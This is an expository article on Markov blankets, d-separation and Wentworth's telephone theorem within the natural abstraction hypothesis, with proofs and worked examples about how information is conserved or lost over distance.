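# Markov blankets and information at a distance in the natural abstraction hypothesis

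## Causal graphs, conditional independence and Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for networks of random variables, where a statistician who knows the variables in a given variable's blanket can ignore all the others when predicting it. Two later theories use the idea more ambitiously. The natural abstraction hypothesis applies it to the concepts that minds form, and the free energy principle applies it to living and thinking systems.

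The natural abstraction hypothesis, as John Wentworth (2021) describes it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has three parts. First, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, for example, but only its rotation angle matters for predicting the rest of the gearbox. Second, people use these summaries as their everyday concepts. Third, a wide variety of cognitive architectures, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis because of AI alignment. People care about trees and other people, not quantum states, so it matters whether a machine shares those concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that minds converge on the same concepts from the claim about what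 mathematical form those concepts take. Markov blankets belong to the mathematical claim. In Wentworth's argument, any information that one part of the world carries about a distant part must pass through a long series of nested blankets.

The free energy principle is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that, under stated conditions, a system with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the causes of its sensory states. The blanket serves as the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and consists of sensory and active states. Free energy here is a statistical quantity, an upper bound on how surprising a system's observations are under a model of what produces them. In active inference, the account of perception and action built on the principle, both reduce free energy. Perception does this by adjusting beliefs to fit the observations, and action does it by changing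 the world so that new observations fit the beliefs.

The two programmes may not mean the same thing by "Markov blanket", since the free energy literature may not use the term consistently itself. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this literature conflates "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistician's model, with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. Any comparison has to start from Pearl's original definition, which requires a little probability theory.

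### Directed graphs and conditional independence

Pearl's networks are directed acyclic graphs: nodes joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. Each node stands for a random variable. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second and the second a child of the first. A node's descendants are its children, their children and so on. A joint distribution fits the graph if it splits into one factor per node, each factor giving the probabilities of that node's values for fixed values of its parents. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, write this factorisation as

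$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{\pi(i)}),$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the set of parents of node $i$.

A graph constrains a distribution only through its missing arrows. An arbitrary distribution over three bits takes seven numbers to specify (eight probabilities that must sum to one). If the bits form a chain $A\to B\to C$, five numbers are enough: one for $A$, two for $B$ (one for each value of $A$) and two for $C$ (one for each value of $B$). Including an arrow adds no constraint. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that variables that are all independent of one another fit every graph over them. Calling the graph causal adds the interpretation that an arrow stands for direct influence, but the results about independence need only the factorisation.

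Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define $X$ and $Y$ as conditionally independent given $Z$ if

$$P(x,y\mid z)=P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)$$

for all values $x$ and $y$ and every value $z$ with non-zero probability. Put differently, someone who already knows $Z$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Y$. $Z$ then screens off $X$ from $Y$.

Suppose that in the chain, $A$ is a fair coin flip, $B$ copies $A$ correctly nine times in ten, and $C$ copies $B$ with the same reliability. $C$ agrees with $A$ if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.81+0.01=0.82$, so $A$ is a fairly good guide to $C$. But once we know that $B=1$, the probability that $C=1$ is 0.9 whether $A$ was 0 or 1, so $B$ screens off $A$ from $C$.

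Mutual information puts a size on these dependences. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

The entropy $H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ is the standard measure of uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after learning $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$ is the difference between them. If $A$ is a fair coin flip, it has an entropy of one bit. If $B$ is a copy of $A$ with a 10% error rate, learning $B$ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $A$, so $I(A;B)$ is 0.53 bits. If $C$ is a copy of $B$ with the same error rate, it differs from $A$ 18% of the time. Learning $C$ therefore leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about $A$, and $I(A;C)$ is 0.32 bits.

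The second number could not have been larger than the first. By the data processing inequality, if $A$ influences $C$ only through $B$, then $I(A;C)\le I(A;B)$: nobody can process a message so as to add information about its source. The proof is short. What $B$ and $C$ together reveal about $A$ splits in two ways,

$$I(A;B,C)=I(A;B)+I(A;C\mid B)=I(A;C)+I(A;B\mid C).$$

In a chain the term $I(A;C\mid B)$ is zero, because $B$ screens off $A$ from $C$. That leaves $I(A;B)=I(A;C)+I(A;B\mid C)$, and the last term cannot be negative. In the example it is 0.21 bits, which is the information $B$ provides about $A$ once $C$ is known, and no processing of $C$ can recover it.

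### How a common effect creates dependence

In the chain, learning the middle variable makes the two end variables independent. Two variables that are connected only through a common cause also become independent once that cause is known. Learning a common effect can instead make two independent causes dependent.

Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Two people set the switches by each tossing a fair coin, so the positions $X$ and $Y$ are independent and their mutual information is zero. Let $Z$ be the state of the lamp. If the lamp is on and the first switch is up, the second must be down. Given $Z$, each switch position determines the other, so $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is one bit. The switches do not influence each other, but observing the lamp rules out half of the combinations, and the positions are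 correlated in those that remain.

A node like $Z$, where two arrows meet head to head, is called a collider. Indirect evidence about a collider also makes its causes dependent, but more weakly. If a passer-by sees only a glow under the door, which correctly indicates the lamp's state nine times in ten, the dependence between the switches is 0.53 bits.

Pearl and colleagues combine these cases into a single rule, d-separation. A path between two nodes $X$ and $Y$ can follow arrows in either direction. Given a set $Z$ of known variables, the path is active if every collider on it is in $Z$ or has a descendant in $Z$, and every other node on it is outside $Z$. If no path between $X$ and $Y$ is active, then $Z$ d-separates them, and they are conditionally independent given $Z$ in every distribution that fits the graph. If $Z$ does not d-separate them, they are dependent given $Z$ in some distribution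 that fits the graph, so the graph alone implies no further conditional independences.

Their example is a graph of five nodes with the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4 and 4→5. Given only node 1, nodes 2 and 3 are independent, because conditioning on 1 blocks one path between them and the unobserved collider 4 blocks the other. Given both 1 and 5, they are no longer guaranteed to be independent, because 5 is a descendant of 4 and observing it opens the path through 4. Conditioning on another node can therefore remove an independence, which is why the definition of a Markov blanket has to treat a node's children carefully.

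### Pearl's blanket

A Markov blanket of a node, as Pearl and colleagues use the term, is a set of other variables given which the node is independent of everything outside the set. In any network, the node's parents, its children, and the children's other parents (called co-parents or spouses) form a Markov blanket. Co-parents are needed because each child is a collider, so knowing the child makes its parents informative about one another.

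The Markov blanket of node 2 in the five-node graph is therefore {1, 3, 4}. Node 1 is its parent, node 4 its child and node 3 its co-parent, and together they screen off node 2 from node 5, the only other variable. The set {1, 4} would not be a blanket, because conditioning on node 4 activates the path 2→4←3, so node 3 would still carry information about node 2.

In larger networks, a Markov blanket can greatly reduce the number of variables needed to estimate a node. Bruineberg and colleagues draw a network of twenty variables in which one node has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Anyone estimating that node needs those six variables and can disregard the other thirteen. Statisticians ordinarily use blankets for this purpose, which involves no claim about physical boundaries.

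The definition carries over from single nodes to sets. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) defines the blanket of a set $S$ as the smallest set $M$ outside $S$ such that $S$ is independent of all remaining variables given $M$, for any distribution that fits the graph. Many authors call this smallest set the Markov boundary and use "blanket" for any set that gives this independence, which is the usage here. The smallest blanket of {4, 5} is {2, 3}, the parents of node 4 outside the set. Given nodes 2 and 3, node 1 is irrelevant to nodes 4 and 5.

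The set on the other side of the same division, {1, 2, 3}, has the blanket {4}, because given node 4, node 5 provides no further information about the first three nodes. Cohen and Parmentier describe the two blankets as the outer and inner boundary of a set. A single division of the graph thus has at least two blankets, one made of nodes just outside the set and one of nodes just inside it.

### Blankets as cuts through edges

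In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth instead defines a blanket as a cut that severs some of the graph's arrows and divides the graph into two pieces. The variables on one side are independent of those on the other given the values carried by the severed arrows. His physical example is a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can interact with the outside only through the walls or through the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening.

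Arrows do not ordinarily have values, but we can picture each one as carrying its parent's value to its child. Knowing the values on a cut then means knowing the value of every parent whose arrow crosses it.

These source nodes form a blanket in Pearl's sense. Suppose the nodes are divided into a left and a right side, and let $M$ be the set of all nodes that have an arrow to the opposite side. Let $u$ be any node on the left and $v$ any node on the right, both outside $M$. There is no arrow between them, because the node it came from would be in $M$. They also have no common child. If they had one on the left, the arrow from $v$ to it would cross the cut, so $v$ would be in $M$. If the child were on the right, $u$ would be in $M$ for the same reason.

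The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines the moral graph of a network as the graph made by linking every two nodes that share a child and then dropping the arrowheads. (The name refers to "marrying" the parents.) If a set of nodes blocks every path between two groups in the moral graph, the groups are conditionally independent given that set. Once $M$ is removed, no link in the moral graph joins left to right, so $M$ blocks every path and the two sides are conditionally independent given $M$. The factorisation gives the same result. The factor for a node on the left involves only that node and its parents, and any of those parents on the right are in $M$. The joint distribution is therefore a product of one function of the left side and $M$ and another of the right side and $M$, which is equivalent to conditional independence given $M$.

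The converse also holds, so Wentworth's cuts and Pearl's sets describe the same separations. Suppose a set $M$ d-separates all the remaining nodes into two groups. No member of $M$ can have parents in both groups, since it would then be a collider with a known value, and an active path through it would connect the groups. So each member of $M$ can be placed on the same side as its parents outside $M$, or on either side if it has none, and every arrow that crosses the resulting line starts in $M$.

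The cut makes a separate rule for co-parents unnecessary. To find the blanket of node 2, we draw a line around node 2 and its child, node 4. The arrows 1→2, 3→4 and 4→5 cross this line, and their sources, nodes 1, 3 and 4, are exactly Pearl's blanket. The parent (1) and the co-parent (3) are included because their arrows cross inwards, and the child (4) because its arrow crosses outwards.

A line around node 2 alone is a legitimate cut but a useless one. The arrows crossing it start at nodes 1 and 2, so node 2 becomes part of the blanket and nothing remains inside to screen off. The line around nodes 2 and 4 would give a different blanket if node 4 had no arrow to node 5. No crossing arrow would start at node 4, so the blanket would be {1, 3} and node 4 would stay inside with its parent, node 2. The resulting statement would be as true as Pearl's, but it would be about the pair rather than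 node 2 alone.

### Structural and statistical blankets

Every blanket described so far is structural, meaning that it cuts every path between two parts of a graph, so the parts are independent given the blanket whatever numbers go into the factors. A statistical blanket is any random variable that makes two groups of variables independent when we condition on it, whether or not it is a set of nodes in a graph.

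A structural blanket can hold more information than is needed to screen off one variable from another, even in a three-node chain $A\to B\to C$. Let $B$ be a number from 1 to 6, and suppose that $C$ depends only on whether $B$ is odd or even. The structural blanket between $A$ and $C$ is $B$, which can hold up to 2.58 bits. But the parity of $B$ is enough to screen off $A$ from $C$, and it holds at most one bit. Parity is a function of $B$ rather than a node in the graph, so it can't be identified from the arrows alone. The gas example in Wentworth and Lorell has the same form on a larger scale. Given the temperature, the molecular states of well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium are independent, though temperature need not be the value of any one variable in a graph of molecules.

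Unlike structural blankets, statistical blankets can also depend on a numerical coincidence. In the staircase lamp example, an arrow runs from the first switch to the lamp, so no structural blanket lies between them. But if the other person sets the second switch by tossing a fair coin, the lamp is on half the time whichever way the first switch points, so the first switch and the lamp are independent without conditioning on anything. If that coin instead comes up heads 60% of the time, they are no longer independent.

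Every structural blanket is therefore a statistical one, but the converse is false. The statistical definition can find smaller blankets, and it can apply where no graph is available. However, it depends on the exact distribution, and a blanket that is a function of many variables scattered through a graph may not identify a location for a boundary.

### Whether every cut is trivially a blanket

A sceptic may object that this definition is trivial. The arrows mark every direct effect of one variable on another, and a blanket consists of the sources of whichever arrows cross a line, so any line would produce one. Calling it a blanket seems to mean only that the two sides are independent except in the ways they are dependent.

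Given the graph, any dividing line does give a blanket, but this assumes that the graph includes every channel. Calling $B$ a blanket between $A$ and $C$ means claiming that no other route connects them, and that claim can be false. Suppose that in the chain of copied bits, $C$ copies $A$ directly one time in five and follows $B$ as before the rest of the time. When $B=1$, the probability that $C=1$ is now 0.92 if $A$ was 1 and 0.72 if $A$ was 0, whereas in the simple chain it is 0.9 in both cases. An experimenter with enough data would see the gap and conclude that $B$ is not a blanket. Scientists often test whether one variable mediates between two others in order to find out what the graph is.

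A Markov blanket is uninformative in a graph with no missing arrows, because such a graph rules out no dependencies. Suppose we put the variables in some order and draw an arrow from each one to all the later ones. Every distribution over those variables fits this graph. However we cut the graph in two, the last variable lies on one side and every variable on the other side sends it an arrow, so the blanket contains that entire other side. The cut still meets the definition of a blanket, but it leaves no variables on that side to be independent of anything.

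How informative a blanket is about the world therefore depends on how sparse the graph is and on the modeller's reasons for leaving arrows out. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth's reason is the locality of physics. Each region directly influences only its neighbours, so a signal must pass through many layers of variables to travel a long distance. Even starlight, which seems to reach the eye in a single hop, crosses every stretch of mostly empty space in between, and could weaken or hit something in any of them.

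## Nested blankets and the telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, the first player whispers a message to the second, who whispers it to the third, and so on. Wentworth models the physical world as a very long game of telephone. A toaster's temperature affects a thermometer across the kitchen only through the air in between, where each layer of molecules affects the next. *The Telephone Theorem* claims that many such layers lie between distant things, and shows mathematically that after enough layers, any remaining information about the start must pass from each layer to the next with almost no further loss.

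### From local physics to a chain of blankets

The physical claim depends on the locality of physics, which Wentworth links to the light-speed limit in episode 15 of the AI safety interview podcast AXRP (2022). In a causal graph of the universe, arrows would therefore join only neighbouring patches of spacetime.

We can draw a small ball of spacetime around the toaster, a larger ball around that one, and so on. The surface of each ball cuts the graph in two, so the sources of the arrows that cross it form a Markov blanket. We label these blankets $M_0$, $M_1$, $M_2$ and so on, from the inside out. They are nested because each one separates all the earlier ones from the rest of the graph. Any influence of the toaster on a distant thermometer has to cross every surface in between.

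Nested blankets form a Markov chain,

$$M_0\to M_1\to M_2\to\cdots,$$

which means that given $M_n$, the later blankets are independent of the earlier ones. This takes a short check, since neighbouring blankets can share variables. An arrow that starts inside ball $n$ and ends outside a larger ball must also cross the surface of ball $n$, so its source belongs to $M_n$. Every other member of a later blanket lies outside ball $n$. By the same reasoning, every member of an earlier blanket either lies inside ball $n$ or belongs to $M_n$. Once we know $M_n$, whatever is still unknown about the earlier blankets is on one side of the cut and whatever is still unknown about the later ones is on the other, and a blanket makes its two sides independent.

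The chain has no built-in unit of length. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the spheres could be tightly or loosely packed, so ten layers might span a millimetre or a mile. Wentworth agreed. The theorem concerns the limit of many layers, and the chosen sequence of blankets defines what "far away" means. The blankets don't have to be surfaces in space. For a box of gas, Wentworth uses snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, so "far away" means much later.

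The choice of sequence affects the result. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. Wentworth replied that blankets drawn along different directions can yield different abstractions, because each direction conserves different information. Wentworth and Lorell's later concept of natural latents does not need a sequence.

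### The theorem and its proof

By the data processing inequality, $I(M_0;M_n)$ never rises as $n$ grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, which may be zero. Only a limited number of steps can therefore lose a given amount of information or more. If $M_0$ is a two-bit message, at most 20 steps can each lose 0.1 bits or more, however long the chain is.

The telephone theorem is about the posterior $P(M_0\mid M_n)$, the probabilities that someone who knows $M_n$ should give to the possible values of $M_0$. Lawrence Chan gives a formal version in *Natural Abstractions*, for any Markov chain of variables that are discrete or have probability densities. There are functions $f_n$ with two properties. First, $f_n(M_n)$ keeps everything that $M_n$ reveals about the start:

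$$P(M_0\mid M_n)=P(M_0\mid f_n(M_n)).$$

Second, $f_n(M_n)$ converges in probability to some random variable $f_\infty$, meaning that the chance that they differ by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero. The posterior can serve as $f_n$.

With that choice the first property is close to trivial, since someone who already knows what $M_n$ implies about $M_0$ has no further use for $M_n$ in predicting it. The second needs a proof, which starts from the information that disappears between layer $n$ and some later layer $n+k$. Because $M_n$ screens off $M_0$ from $M_{n+k}$, the two-way split behind the data processing inequality gives

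$$I(M_0;M_n)-I(M_0;M_{n+k})=I(M_0;M_n\mid M_{n+k}).$$

The left side goes to zero as $n$ grows, whatever $k$ is, because the information levels off. The right side is an average distance between two posteriors, one based on both layers and one based on the later layer alone. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. But the posterior based on both layers is simply $P(M_0\mid M_n)$, again because $M_n$ screens off $M_0$ from $M_{n+k}$. So

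$$I(M_0;M_n\mid M_{n+k})=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(M_0\mid M_n)\,\big\|\,P(M_0\mid M_{n+k})\big)\big].$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence implies a small gap between probabilities. For example, if the remaining loss is below 0.02 nats, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two posteriors assign to any event is at most 0.1 in root mean square. The posterior therefore hardly changes after some layer, so the sequence of posteriors converges.

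This proof needs the information to be finite. If $M_0$ is a length with infinitely many decimal places and the first few layers copy it exactly, the subtraction above makes no sense for those layers. A shorter argument avoids the problem. Pick any event concerning $M_0$, and let $p_n$ be its probability given $M_n$. Someone who knows the layers from $n+1$ onwards, but not layer $n$, can find $p_{n+1}$ by averaging $p_n$ over the possible values of $M_n$:

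$$p_{n+1}=\mathbb{E}[\,p_n\mid M_{n+1},M_{n+2},\dots].$$

This is where the Markov property comes in. Given $M_n$, the later layers add nothing about $M_0$, so $p_n$ is already the probability given layer $n$ and everything after it. A sequence in which each term is an average of the previous one in this sense is a reverse martingale. Averaging reduces spread, and the amount by which it does so is also the mean squared change in the probability:

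$$\mathbb{E}[(p_n-p_{n+k})^2]=\mathbb{E}[p_n^2]-\mathbb{E}[p_{n+k}^2].$$

The terms on the right never increase with $n$ and can't go below zero, so their difference goes to zero and the probabilities converge. The martingale convergence theorem gives a stronger conclusion than Chan's version does, namely that for each event, the probabilities converge in an individual run of the chain with probability one.

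The limit is the probability of the event given the tail of the chain, meaning the facts about the chain that no finite number of layers can affect. In *Survey*, a review of how information flows down branching networks, Mossel derives a related equivalence from the Markov property. Information about the root survives at unlimited depth exactly when some event in the tail has probability strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise the tail contains no uncertain facts that could depend on the root.

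Both proofs use only the factorisation into a chain, so the arrows need not be causal. A distribution that factorises along a chain in one direction also does so in the other. For example, if $M_0$ is today's weather and $M_n$ is the complete state of the atmosphere $n$ days ago, the theorem applies even though the causes run from $M_n$ to $M_0$. Causal locality is needed only to explain why the world should contain long chains of blankets.

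Wentworth summarizes the result as "All information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run." *Natural Abstractions* quotes this summary but considers the theorem itself much narrower. The theorem holds both for chains that lose nothing and for chains that lose nearly everything, and it doesn't limit how much information survives. It also doesn't require exact conservation at any finite layer, although that case is the easiest to understand.

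### Exact conservation requires a deterministic constraint

Suppose that $M_2$ contains exactly as much information about $M_0$ as $M_1$ does. Then $I(M_0;M_1\mid M_2)=0$, so $M_2$ screens off $M_0$ from $M_1$, just as $M_1$ screens off $M_0$ from $M_2$. The posterior given both layers must therefore equal the posterior given either one:

$$P(M_0\mid M_1=m_1)=P(M_0\mid M_2=m_2)$$

for every pair of values $m_1$ and $m_2$ that can occur together. Write $f_1(m_1)$ for the left side and $f_2(m_2)$ for the right side. Then $f_1(M_1)=f_2(M_2)$ with probability one, which is a deterministic constraint: a quantity that we can compute from either blanket with the same result.

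Conversely, suppose that $f_1(M_1)=f_2(M_2)$ always holds, and that each blanket is informative about $M_0$ only through this shared quantity. Learning either blanket then gives the same posterior over $M_0$ as learning the shared quantity, so no information about $M_0$ is lost between them. In the party game, if the players garble the words but always pass on a message of the same length, the length is a deterministic constraint, and the last player can report it correctly however long the line is.

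The functions can differ from layer to layer, so the message can change form. If each layer of air around the toaster is exactly five degrees cooler than the one before it, anyone who knows this can add the missing degrees back. The constraint is then that the temperature of layer $n$ plus $5n$ degrees is the same for every layer. Small air currents destroy more information than the cooling does, because nobody can predict them well enough to correct for them.

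For the box of gas, each blanket is a complete microscopic snapshot. The molecules' chaotic collisions quickly amplify quantum uncertainty, so the position of one molecule now doesn't help predict the state of the gas much later. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot. These three constraints are equivalent to the temperature, density and pressure that people use to describe a gas, and *The Telephone Theorem* offers this as a reason they do. If physicists found another constraint on the molecules' motion, they might want to add it to the list.

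The gas example depends on noise as well as chaos. If the molecules followed exact, reversible laws and nothing outside disturbed them, each snapshot would determine all the others. The entire microscopic state would then count as a deterministic constraint, and no information would disappear. *Natural Abstractions* lists locality, noise and chaos as the reasons most information doesn't spread. Because of locality, a message must pass through many layers. Variables outside the model disturb it at each layer, and chaos makes the disturbances grow quickly.

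When each blanket has finitely many possible values, we can find the constraints by drawing a dot for each value of $M_1$ and each value of $M_2$, and linking two dots if those values can occur together. Any quantity that both blankets determine is the same at both ends of every link, so it is constant on each connected piece of the diagram. If the whole diagram is connected, the only deterministic constraints are constants, which carry no information.

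*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) describes a sharper version of this fact, which Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács proved in 1976. For a given distribution of $M_1$, the diagram is connected if and only if there is a fraction $\eta<1$ such that $M_2$ retains at most $\eta$ of the information $M_1$ has about any earlier variable. So a step without a constraint loses at least a fixed percentage of the information, even if errors are rare.

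### A two-bit message

Suppose $M_0$ consists of two independent fair bits. At each step the first bit stays the same and the second flips with probability 0.1. The diagram of possible pairs has four dots on each side and splits into two disconnected pieces, one for each value of the first bit, so the first bit is the only nontrivial deterministic constraint.

After $n$ steps the second bit is still correct with probability $(1+0.8^n)/2$. The information about the original message falls as follows.

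| Steps | Chance that the second bit is correct | Information about the first bit | Information about the second bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 1 | 0.079 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |

For a bit that flips with probability $\delta$, the fraction $\eta$ is $(1-2\delta)^2$, or 0.64 in this case. The first step keeps 53% of the information about the second bit, and the next keeps 60% of what is left. The fraction kept at each later step approaches 64% but never reaches it.

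The posterior shows the same pattern. Someone who receives the message (1, 0) after ten steps should be certain that the first bit was 1, and give a probability of 0.554 to the second having been 0. With more steps this probability approaches one half, so the limit $f_\infty$ depends only on the first bit. The posteriors converge to this limit, but no two successive ones are equal, because each step moves the probability for the second bit slightly closer to one half.

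### How fast information disappears

In this example ten steps come close to the limit, but in general the theorem does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. *Natural Abstractions* criticises the focus on infinite limits for this reason. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise would have erased all information about the gear, including its speed. Most of the abstractions people use may be like the gear's speed, relevant only within some range.

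For example, if the second bit of the two-bit message flips with probability 0.001 per step, the message still contains 0.56 bits about that bit's original value after 100 steps, but almost none after 10,000. The limit is the same as before, so an observer 100 steps away who relied on it would ignore the second bit even though it is still informative.

Counting losses gives a weak result for finite distances. The losses cannot add up to more than the initial information, so at least one of the first $N$ steps must lose no more than $1/N$ of it. For a two-bit message, this bound soon becomes strict as $N$ grows. But the molecules in a litre of air have an entropy of nearly $10^{24}$ bits, so guaranteeing a step that loses no more than one bit would take about that many layers.

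To say anything useful about finite distances, we need to know something about the noise. For whole networks, Polyanskiy and Wu assign each node a fraction $\eta$, based on how noisily it responds to its parents, and imagine deleting each node independently with probability $1-\eta$. The share of the information about a source that reaches a distant set of nodes is at most the probability that an unbroken path from the source to that set remains. For a chain of ten noisy copies of a bit, each with $\eta=0.64$, that probability is $0.64^{10}$, or about 0.012, and the true share is 0.008. In a network with many parallel routes, an unbroken path is more likely to remain, so the bound is higher.

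### Constraints that hold only in the limit

Parallel routes can also carry information over unlimited distances without exact constraints. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each new piece, and so on. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Layer $n$ contains $2^n$ strings, and the layers are nested blankets in a graph shaped like a binary tree.

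No quantity that depends on the original length stays exactly the same from one layer to the next, because every new string has its own error. Yet the average length in each layer carries information to any depth. The average of layer $n$ differs from that of the layer before only by the mean of $2^n$ independent errors, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma/2^{n/2}$. If $\sigma$ is 1 mm, the first layer's average typically differs from the original string by 0.7 mm, but the averages of the ninth and tenth layers differ by only 0.03 mm. The variances of these changes add up to

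$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots+\tfrac1{2^n}\right)=\sigma^2\left(1-2^{-n}\right).$$

However deep the layer, its average is therefore at least as accurate as one direct measurement of the original string with error $\sigma$.

Suppose the original length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $3\sigma$. The first layer then contains 2.12 bits about it, and the information falls towards 1.66 bits in later layers. Without doubling, in a single line of strings each cut to match the one before, the error grows to $\sigma\sqrt n$ after $n$ cuts, and the hundredth string contains only 0.06 bits about the original length.

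The averages of two successive layers have zero probability of being exactly equal, at any depth. The constraint $f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ may thus fail at every step while the difference between its two sides shrinks to zero. Wentworth allows for this in his AXRP interview, where he says that information survives if the layers conserve it "arbitrarily perfectly" as it travels.

Not all constraints of this kind work through an average of independent errors, although Wentworth, who raised the question, suspected that they do. Suppose a single bit passes down a line with no copying, and the probability of a flip starts at 0.1 and halves at every step. Far down the line the bit is still correct about 82.5% of the time, so 0.33 bits of information survive without any averaging. This chain is artificial, since something would have to make each step more reliable than the last. But Mossel also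 describes branching networks, related to secret sharing, where the noise is the same everywhere and a deep layer contains information about the root even though the number of nodes with each value contains none. A plain average depends only on those numbers, so it can't carry the information.

### Noisy bits on trees and grids

Copying doesn't always save a message. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, analysed a process like Wentworth's strings in which the message is a single bit. A fair coin flip sets the bit at the root of a tree, and each node then receives its parent's bit, with an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of getting the wrong one. If every node has two children, information about the root survives at unlimited depth only if

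$$2(1-2\varepsilon)^2>1,$$

which requires an error rate below about 14.6%.

Each generation doubles the number of copies, but each additional noisy link multiplies the information in a single copy by at most $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Evans and colleagues prove that a whole layer contains no more information about the root than the sum of what its nodes contain separately, which is at most $2^n(1-2\varepsilon)^{2n}$ bits in layer $n$. With an error rate of 20%, this bound is $0.72^n$ bits. The twentieth layer has more than a million copies, which together contain at most 0.0014 bits about the root.

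Below the threshold, a simple majority vote recovers some of the information. Mossel gives a short proof, which counts each node as $+1$ or $-1$ and adds up the layer. If the root is $+1$ and the error rate is 10%, the expected total in layer $n$ is $(2\times0.8)^n=1.6^n$. The standard deviation of the total grows at the same rate, settling at about 1.13 times the expected total, so the vote still favors the correct value at any depth. With an error rate of 20%, the expected total grows only as $1.2^n$ while the standard deviation grows roughly as $1.41^n$, so the expected total becomes negligible compared with the random variation as $n$ increases.

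The strings have no such threshold, since their message survives for any $\sigma$. Cutting errors change a string's length, but on average each new string is as long as its parent, whereas a bit's chance of flipping moves its expected value closer to zero in every generation, so the signal weakens as it spreads.

In both cases the surviving information is carried by the layer as a whole. At an error rate of 10%, a single node in the twentieth layer matches the root only 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. The telephone theorem is about the information in an entire blanket, and an observer who sees only one point on it may know far less.

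Information also survives more easily in trees than in physical space, because the layers of a tree grow exponentially, while the surface of a sphere grows only with the square of its radius. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, point out that if the layers of a tree grow more slowly than exponentially, the root's bit always disappears. They then let nodes have several parents, so that the nodes can correct errors. If each node takes a majority vote of three or more noisy inputs and the noise is below a threshold, the layers need to grow only as the logarithm of their depth for the bit to survive. For someone who does not know the wiring, the average of a layer again contains everything the layer reveals about the root.

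In those networks, however, each node takes its inputs from random places in the previous layer, which locality would rule out. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, study a local version in which layer $k$ is a row of $k+1$ nodes, and each node away from the ends combines noisy bits from two neighbours in the row above. The root's bit disappears at any noise level if these nodes all output the logical AND of their inputs, or all output the XOR (which is 1 when exactly one input is 1). With a third rule, NAND, random wiring can preserve the bit at error rates below about 9%, but numerical evidence suggests the grid still loses it.

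They conjecture that no rule shared by all nodes can preserve the bit in two dimensions, counting depth as one, but that some rule can in three or more if the noise is low enough. In two dimensions each layer is a row, and a node at the edge of a large patch of wrong values has one value on its left and another on its right, with nothing local to show which is wrong. In three dimensions each layer is a plane, where a patch has corners, and a suitable rule can shrink the patch from them. Whether a message survives many local interactions thus depends on the noise, the number of dimensions and how neighbours combine their inputs.

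### Starlight and repeated questions

Starlight appears to travel from a star to an eye in a single hop. This becomes a real objection to the telephone theorem if a modeller draws the path as one arrow. That arrow crosses every cut between the star and the eye, so the star belongs to every blanket, and every blanket contains complete information about it. The theorem still holds in this model, but it isn't useful.

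The theorem becomes informative again if the graph includes the space in between. The message is then the light wave in each region, and Wentworth explains the apparent hop by saying that every region passes the message on almost perfectly and in the same form. A photograph preserves information through time in the same way. Someone who looks at a hundred-year-old picture of a star ten light years away receives information that has passed through 110 years of intermediate states, and the picture could have faded or burned in any of the last hundred.

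Another objection is that people often recover information after losing it. Suppose a friend answers a yes-or-no question in a noisy room, and the listener has a 10% chance of mishearing. The listener then has 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A week later the listener asks again and hears clearly. The listener's information about the original answer has apparently risen to 1 bit, which the data processing inequality forbids in a Markov chain.

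The listener's successive states don't form a Markov chain, because the second answer came from the friend's memory. A blanket between the first conversation and the second has to block every path between them, so it includes the friend's memory as well as the listener's. That blanket contained the full bit all week. If the friend had forgotten the answer and no other trace of it remained, the friend could only have guessed when asked again.

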